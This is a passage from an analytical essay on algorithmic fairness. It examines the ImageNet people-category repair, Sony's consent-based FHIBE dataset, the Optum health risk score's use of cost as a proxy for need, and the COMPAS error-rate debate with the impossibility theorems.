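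Their example is Diversity in Faces, a more varied dataset that IBM built in response to critics who had shown that its software often failed to recognise darker-skinned faces. IBM took almost a million photographs from Flickr without the knowledge of the people in them, and recorded features such as skull shape and facial symmetry. This is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Yann LeCun did about PULSE, that more varied data is the main remedy.

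ImageNet Roulette exaggerates the practical danger because it used only the people categories, while most research used the contest set, which has only three people categories, all harmless. ImageNet's makers foresaw part of the problem and in 2009 removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this caught only the words that WordNet's editors had flagged. Twelve graduate students later read all 2,832 people categories, so a check by hand would have been feasible from the start.

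### The repair

Those students took part in a repair of the dataset that the ImageNet team had begun in September 2018, a year before the essay appeared. The team stopped downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and then filtered the people categories twice.

The students, who came from four countries, first rated each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive categories included slurs and profanity. Sensitive ones, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, could hurt someone if misapplied. Their instructions were to mark a category as unsafe if they could think of "any reason why it would be bad to include" it. This is a judgement about inductive risk, because the team thought that leaving in one harmful label was worse than losing many harmless ones. The team therefore removed "Orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as the slurs, though a more lenient rule would probably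 have kept those two.

Online workers then rated how easy it was to form a mental image of each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team kept categories that averaged at least 4, such as "cashier" (4.20), and removed the rest, such as "bookworm" (3.77). The team chose this threshold after looking through the results and said other researchers could change it.

| Stage | Who judged | People categories left | Photographs left |
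|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe categories removed | 12 graduate students | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Hard-to-picture categories removed | Online workers | 158 | 133,697 |

The second rating was a proxy, and Yang and colleagues point out where it failed. Workers could easily picture a daughter, so "daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few workers knew the word.

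Testing which categories a model can learn would not have been a safe substitute, because a model can score well on a category even when its labels are wrong. When the team trained a network on 143 of the categories, it was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. But it was right 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed ancient objects, some with no person in them, and the network could easily tell these from photographs of people.

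The team also had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining photographs, drawn from 139 categories. On average, only 6.2% of the people had dark skin, but in the category "rapper" 66.4% did.

To correct such imbalances, the team proposed an online tool that would remove some pictures of over-represented groups. If a category had 200 photographs of men and 40 of women, and a user asked for equal numbers, the tool would return 36 of each. It would always leave out a tenth of the smaller group so that nobody could work out how the workers had classified a missing person. Users could also ask for the proportions in a census, so they would choose between an equal dataset and a realistic one.

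The team decided not to publish the workers' judgements about individual photographs, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress that person. The team acknowledged that without these judgements, other researchers can't use the pictures to measure whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

### What the repair left open

In a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the repair as a first step but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could go. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) studied the repaired dataset in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. The 158 surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relationship to someone outside the picture. Luccioni and Crawford think it is always a mistake to assign an identity to someone from a photograph, because identity depends on people's circumstances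 and on how they see themselves.

This argument is convincing for "stranger" and "daughter", but weaker for things people visibly do. In a post about the repair, Yang and colleagues give the example of spotting swimmers for safety monitoring, where a system that didn't classify people would be useless. They also ask in their paper whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". That label describes what the picture shows and leaves open who the person is, and it would work just as well for many purposes.

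Nobody had asked the people in the photographs for their consent, and the repair did not address this. Yang and colleagues placed the ethics and privacy of those pictured outside the scope of their paper. The students had rated only words, so a "safe" category could still contain a photograph that its subject would hate. Luccioni and Crawford found people asleep on trains, a close-up of a woman giving birth, and identifiable children. They also found that 25,593 photographs from the old people categories were still in the dataset under other labels. In 2022 the ImageNet team released a version of the contest set with the faces obscured, and systems trained on it were only slightly less accurate. Obscuring faces gives people some privacy, but their pictures are still used without their consent.

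Few developers seem to have adopted the repaired dataset. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 publicly available models trained on versions of the full ImageNet, and only one used the repaired version. At least 62 used versions that still had the old categories, including Google's and Microsoft's own copies. Some of these models predated the repair, but 20 came after it. The survey also weakens the defence that research mostly used the contest set, since these models were trained on the insulting labels too.

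Crawford and Paglen point out that when a dataset is withdrawn, researchers who can't see the old pictures and labels can't trace the faults of systems trained on them. Researchers therefore have a good reason to want access, but the people pictured also have a good reason to want the photographs gone. Limiting access to researchers might satisfy both groups, though somebody would have to manage that access.

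### Whether other datasets are similar

*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) examines the documentation of 113 computer-vision datasets from 1994 to 2020, including ImageNet, recording what the makers reported about their work and which qualities they praised. It concludes that the field values efficiency over care, universal datasets over ones made for a particular setting, claims of impartiality over openness about the makers' own viewpoint, and work on models over work on data. Of the 114 publications it covers, 97 presented a new algorithm along with the dataset, and many of these included very little about the data.

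Inferring values from what people leave out is risky, because a short description may only reflect a journal's page limit. One researcher did most of the classifying. The team checked samples of each other's work but did not calculate a rate of agreement. They accept that computer-vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

Interviews provide more direct evidence about motives. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had made widely used datasets of images, text and other material. One had worked on a dataset of videos of people assembling IKEA furniture and had wanted equal numbers of men and women. The team was short of time and money, so it kept everything it had already recorded, and most of the people in it were men. A maker of C4, a huge collection of text from the web, said that at some point a dataset becomes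 "too large to audit". Several interviewees thought that a dataset's size would outweigh its bad examples.

The sample was small, and few people at technology companies would talk. Crawford also co-wrote the 2019 essay and the study of the repaired ImageNet, so the three works are not independent of one another. But what the interviewees said supports the claim that the pattern is common. It also makes the pattern look less ideological than the essay does, because these makers often knew what a better dataset would look like but lacked the resources to build it.

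### A dataset built with consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a dataset from Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese company Sony. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to test whether their systems work equally well for different people, but not to train ordinary models.

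Everyone whose image Sony meant to include had to sign a consent form, and software painted over bystanders. People can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment, which was typically 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony chose most of the categories, but it asked people to report their own age, pronouns and ancestry instead of guessing, and they could write in an answer if none on the list fitted.

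Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and rejected nearly two-thirds of them, often because of faulty consent or copyright forms, so each published picture cost about $30 to collect. At that rate, replacing the 1.18 million photographs of people in the original ImageNet would cost about $35 million. Sony also spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. A dataset with fewer details about each picture would be cheaper, but training sets need far more pictures than test sets.

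Paying people well also attracted fraud. Some contributors apparently sent in photographs of other people, and Sony removed 3,848 suspicious pictures. It then searched the web for a random 400 of the remaining subjects and found 14 of them, which suggests about 3.5% of the rest were doubtful too. Vendors had offered more for groups hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave dishonest contributors a reason to send in pictures of those groups.

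The detailed labels helped Sony explain errors as well as count them. Systems that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the more varied hairstyles in this group. A developer could therefore improve how the system handles varied hairstyles instead of collecting more pictures of women. In another test, systems for finding people in a picture worked better for darker skin in FHIBE but better for lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. The difference in FHIBE disappeared when the team compared only pictures that showed most of the body. Two older general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2, also produced stereotypes. BLIP-2 sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked about a person's occupation.

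People in FHIBE's images tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame, and many systems did better on FHIBE than on pictures taken from the web. A developer who tested only on FHIBE might overestimate how well a system will perform in a crowded street.

### Datasheets

Sony also published a datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the form, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Makers use it to record why they built the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and labelled it, and how others may use it.

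In the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) first call FHIBE "demographically balanced", but in answer to a later question about subgroups, they write that it has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. They also disclose that contributors had to pass an English test and could not live in mainland China or in four American states, including California and Texas. Readers can tell from these answers that FHIBE is a poor choice for testing a system meant for elderly Californians.

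A datasheet's usefulness depends on the answers in it, and research papers often leave out basic facts about their data. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a study by Geiger and others that looked for details such as whether data labellers were trained and paid, and found that most of these details were missing. Scheuerman and colleagues add that most such forms have no question about the dataset makers' values. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, find that the documentation of ImageNet's contest set still lacks enough detail about its sources, categories and labellers for others to judge whether the dataset suits their needs. They want datasheets to include further questions about choices like these and how other choices could have changed the results.

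Even a complete datasheet helps only if developers act on it. ImageNet's faults were widely known by 2020, but developers kept training models on the old version.

### Whether every "ground truth" is constructed

Högberg and colleagues' criticism goes beyond poor documentation. They argue that people construct every "ground truth", the set of answers developers treat as correct, and could have constructed it differently. Their argument covers instrument readings, expert opinions, online workers' votes and artificial data.

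One of their examples is a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers took the facts from a field guide and classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, so later users could not tell which ones those were. In another case, researchers listing fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had a picture of the same spot from before the impact. The list probably left out some new craters because no spacecraft had photographed the spot earlier.

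Högberg and colleagues argue, in reply to objections, that experts are not neutral instruments, since doctors disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same image. They also reply that collecting more data may improve a model but doesn't remove the choices about what to collect and how to label it. They concede that documenting those choices takes work, but think it is necessary.

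Even if people construct all labels, some can still be better than others as long as there are facts for a label to get wrong. The examples don't show that such facts are missing. A person chose to have two classes of mushroom instead of three, but no choice of classes makes a death cap safe to eat. The paper sometimes obscures this by calling the whole process "subjective", although its advice to build several ground truths and compare the results makes sense only if some can turn out better than others.

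Whether a set of labels is good depends partly on its purpose. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. When the team merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%. Sorting terrain into five types is easier than sorting it into 14, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the five labels are better. If a merged type includes both ground where a rover can land and ground where it would get stuck, mission planners need the original 14. Similarly, treating unknown mushrooms as poisonous is sensible for someone picking them to eat, but it would mislead a biologist counting poisonous species.

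ImageNet's labels can be judged in the same way. "Mother" might be adequate for a picture search, since the user probably wants to see a woman holding a child, but it would be dangerous in a system that decided who could collect a child from school. "Kleptomaniac" is unsuitable for both, because a photograph of a woman on a beach towel is not evidence that she steals. FHIBE records a person's natural skin tone, which is more useful for testing whether a system fails people with dark skin, and how their skin tone appears in each photograph, which is more useful for testing whether it fails in poor light.

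## A US health-care risk score: what to predict

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with a family doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to decide which patients to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The fault lay in the target variable, because the score predicted what a patient's care would cost, but health systems used it to judge how much care the patient needed.

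The study did not name the product, but FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### How cost misrepresented need

The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year. Its makers left out race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. Family doctors received information about the rest of the top 45% and decided whether to recommend them for it.

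The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood-pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

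The explanation is that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

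Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, and next year's care will cost $12,000 for the white patient and $10,200 for the Black patient. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score. The Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score.

### The tests it would have passed

The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because it also used cost. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading scores, including this one, by how well they predicted spending.

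The score was also well calibrated for cost in both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Someone comparing selection rates to check for demographic parity might have wrongly concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

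UnitedHealth welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company added that the score was only one of many things a health system should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one hospital had used it.

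The doctors at this hospital corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within groups with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within the same groups, 26.9%. Doctors elsewhere may have done better, but they would still have been using a score that understated how ill their Black patients were.

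### What a different target would have done

In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line from each group were equally ill.

The simulation behind this figure used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off could not gain a place. The figure therefore does not show the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, as *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it.

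The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target between them. These models give a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
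| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also meant the programme would reach sicker patients with lower bills, which matters to an insurer hoping to save money.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and they also measured success by health. But they achieved this without changing the patients, inputs or training process,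 and without giving the model anyone's race.

### Whether it was only a technical mistake

That repair makes the case look like a technical mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable". If everyone agrees that the programme is for people with complex medical needs, researchers can use medical records to show that cost is a poor stand-in for need, without having to settle a moral question.

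However, some of the usual ways of improving a model would have made this one worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used artificial records that the original researchers had designed to resemble the real ones and released. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

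The extra facts helped predict the bill, but the bill partly reflected how easily a patient could get care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a fact improves a simple model if, among otherwise similar people, that fact is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the real goal in the opposite direction. If the proxy differs from the goal only by random error, more information generally helps. A developer therefore needs some idea of why the proxy and the goal differ, which can't be learned from the model's accuracy on the proxy.

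It is also doubtful that everyone agreed on the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable in one respect, because these programmes are partly meant to save money. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025), a paper on the governance of medical AI, describes the underlying choice as between reducing costs and increasing access to care.

Suppose a programme has one place left and three candidates. The first needs dialysis that will cost $90,000 next year whatever a nurse does. The second has six chronic conditions, but a good doctor already keeps them under control. The third has only one condition, badly managed diabetes, and regular calls from a nurse would cut the risk of a hospital stay from 40% to 10%. A model that predicts cost picks the first patient, one that counts conditions picks the second, and one that predicts how much the programme would help picks the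 third.

The health systems avoided this choice by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would also benefit most. That may often be true, but a hospital cannot establish it from records of past illness. It would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, ideally by offering places at random for a while. Even then, someone would have to decide whether to measure the benefit in hospital stays, years of life or money, and whether very sick people should have priority even if the programme would help them less.

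The technical reading is therefore right that cost and illness differ in the data, but it doesn't explain why illness should be the goal. The manufacturer chose to predict cost, as much of the industry did, and each health system that bought the score and acted on it adopted that choice. The new target also required a judgement, because someone had to decide how to weight health against cost.

### What American rules require

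Soon after the study appeared, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", and told the company to show that the score was not discriminatory or stop using it.

A federal rule on such tools followed in 2024, under the section of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health care. It covers formulas and risk-assessment tools as well as AI, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

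Checking a model's inputs can reveal some faults. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), a review of bias in health prediction, discusses kidney-function equations that British clinicians once adjusted for ethnicity. The adjustment could affect whether a Black patient qualified for specialist care or a transplant. But the cost score had no input for race. A hospital might have had to examine the score because it used age and sex, but the list of inputs would not have shown that the racial disparity came from the target.

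The rule on tools is still in force. In October 2025 a court struck down only the gender identity parts of the wider 2024 regulation, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*. Other protections have weakened. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people. It followed a 2025 executive order that presents ending such liability as a way to avoid violating the Constitution and civil rights laws (quoted in Federal Register, 2025).

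The July change did not rewrite the rule on tools, but it makes a Title VI complaint based only on a score's effects much harder to bring. That matters in cases like this one, where the manufacturer left out race and nobody has shown that it meant to disadvantage Black patients.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified medical-record software that offers such a tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available, including its intended use, its training data and how its developer tested it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A hospital could have used such a list to notice that a score for finding sick patients had been tested on cost. In October 2026 the federal office for health information technology, ONC, published a rule that removes the requirement, with most of the rule's changes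 due to take effect at the end of December. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that removing burdensome requirements will increase competition and give developers more time to work on what hospitals need. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the expected savings, but for the whole rule rather than for these disclosures alone.

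### How to test a proxy

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to begin before anyone measures error rates, because they think an audit that doesn't question the goal can approve a model that is "competently predicting the wrong thing". An auditor would ask who defined the problem, which other goals they considered, and what would happen without the system. The auditor would also ask who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and whether people can challenge its decisions. The developer would have to name each proxy and explain why it represents the goal.

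These questions would have made the choice to predict cost harder to overlook. But the industry had never hidden that choice, and a developer could have plausibly defended it, since sick people usually cost more to treat. Comparing cost with other evidence of need, separately for Black and white patients, exposed the fault.

A health system can make the same comparison before it uses a score. It should first write down the goal in ordinary words, such as "find the patients whose illnesses are hardest to manage", and then name what the model predicts. It also needs a separate measure of the goal for at least some patients. The hospital in the study could use blood tests. If patients from different groups have the same score but differ on this measure, the proxy works differently for those groups. A different measure, such as avoidable hospital stays, might show a different gap, so the people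 who set the goal should also help choose the measure.

A small sample can sometimes be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested the AEquity method on 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. Among high-risk patients, the method detected a difference between the groups when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. A developer could run this check before building the full model.

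It is much harder when nobody can observe the goal directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of scores that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people commit the same offences, the one who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to have an arrest record, and there is no equivalent of a blood test to show how many crimes each person committed. They suggest that developers try a range of plausible assumptions about the missing facts and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

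## The COMPAS reoffending score: which errors to equalise

Many American courts and prison authorities use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that predicts reoffending, to help decide bail, sentences and parole. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the score wrongly marked Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that high scores were right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can hardly ever produce equal results for them on both measures.

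### The figures

ProPublica reported that Northpointe's scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from records, and that the company kept its calculations secret. The questions cover topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing and friends who have broken the law, but not race. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of the 137 items play no part in the risk score. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

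ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated both medium and high scores as indicating a risk of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
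|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica's case rests on the two error rates, and Northpointe's on the last row, which comes close to predictive parity.

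Northpointe also objected to ProPublica counting medium scores. ProPublica answered that Northpointe's manual describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies, and that counting only high scores widened the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to have a high score.

Neither cut-off follows from the data. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. By the reasoning used for the bank's threshold, a court that accepted the lowest estimate would act on any risk above 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28%. But 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with *low* scores were arrested again, so this court would have reason to flag the average low-scoring defendant too.

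According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. But if the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the reoffending rate lowers the share of warnings that are right from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding in place but makes the score look less useful than either side thought.

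### Why both statements can be true

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who reoffend is *N* × *p*, and the tool correctly flags a share of them called the true positive rate, TPR, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. That gives *N* × *p* × TPR correct warnings. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all warnings that are correct. For every correct warning there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

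FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The invented hiring tool that screened 200 applicants had a PPV and a TPR of 80% in both groups. For group A, with a base rate of 60%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%. For group B, with a base rate of 30%, it gives 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. Both match the rates found by counting, and only the base rate differs between the two calculations.

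For COMPAS, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 44.8% for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 23.5% for white defendants. The higher base rate alone would make the rate for Black defendants 1.63 times as high as for white defendants. The tool's warnings were slightly more precise for Black defendants, which lowers this ratio by 15%, but the tool also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, which raises it by 38%, to 1.91. Northpointe could therefore fairly say that different base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but not that they made an imbalance of this size unavoidable.

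ProPublica answered the point about base rates with the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but by its own counts the chance was 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a higher score should change one's estimate. A higher score raised the estimated chance of a new arrest from 39% to 59% for a white defendant, but only from 51% to 63% for a Black defendant. The score was therefore less informative about Black defendants, which is a reasonable complaint but differs from ProPublica's claim about who was more likely to reoffend.

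### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova concluded from this formula that if a tool satisfies predictive parity and the base rates of two groups differ, its false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A tool whose warnings are never wrong can also meet all three conditions while missing some reoffenders. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and it can miss the same share of reoffenders in each, but no real reoffending score comes close to this.

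Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express probabilities, with no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who reoffend equals that score.
- *Balance for the negative class:* people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
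- *Balance for the positive class:* people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of a group's reoffenders and *y* that of its other members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, which gives *y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*). The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, that is possible only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0.

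Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect. When one of two defendants reoffended sooner than the other, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem also applies to risk estimates made without software, so a judge working unaided faces the same conflict.

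When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail them. The score that is certain to meet them gives everyone the same number, so a court could not use it to tell who is riskier.

### The case for equal error rates

The argument for equal error rates is that people who behave alike should face the same chance of a mistake. A Black defendant who will not reoffend can reasonably ask why that chance is 45% when it is 23% for a white defendant who also will not reoffend.

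The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers' versions of this view. Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and look at the ratio of false alarms to missed reoffenders. COMPAS raised 1.5 false alarms per missed reoffender for Black defendants and 0.8 for white ones. They treat such a difference as rebuttable evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman is more cautious about a similar ratio, because it changes with the base rate even when a court weighs the two errors identically for everyone. Lazar and Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others.

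Unequal error rates can lead to unequal prison sentences. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives defendants flagged as high risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With sentences of zero and 12 months, and Broward's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Among reoffenders, the difference would be 2.4 months.

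Black defendants' longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a warning were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

Equalising the error rates would also have drawbacks. Suppose COMPAS had made errors about both groups at the rates ProPublica found for all defendants together, 32% false positives and 37% false negatives. About 224 fewer Black defendants and 132 more white defendants would have been wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The tool would also have missed 179 more Black reoffenders and 100 fewer white ones. Its flags would have been correct 67% of the time for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, so it would have failed Northpointe's measure instead. Equalising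 the rates would probably require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, and many people think a court should apply the same cut-off to everyone.

Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping the precision of warnings equal between groups, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let precision differ.

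Error rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, COMPAS had scored all of them low, and none had reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, although the tool would still wrongly flag the same 805 people. A county could therefore lower its false positive rate by making needless arrests. This is a good reason not to use equal error rates as a target, but it does not explain the gap in Broward, which remained when Chouldechova compared people with similar records.

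### The case for calibration

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that of eleven statistical measures proposed as requirements of fairness, only calibration within groups might really be one. He imagines a population in which each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into one of two rooms, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method does not treat anyone worse because of their room.

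Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
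| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

All the measures except calibration differ between the rooms, because room A's coins are easier to predict. If a perfectly fair method can fail a test, passing that test cannot be necessary for fairness. The argument counts against requiring Northpointe's predictive parity as well as ProPublica's equal error rates. Hedden gives a separate reason for keeping calibration. If the same score meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, people using it would have to treat the groups differently or misjudge one of them.

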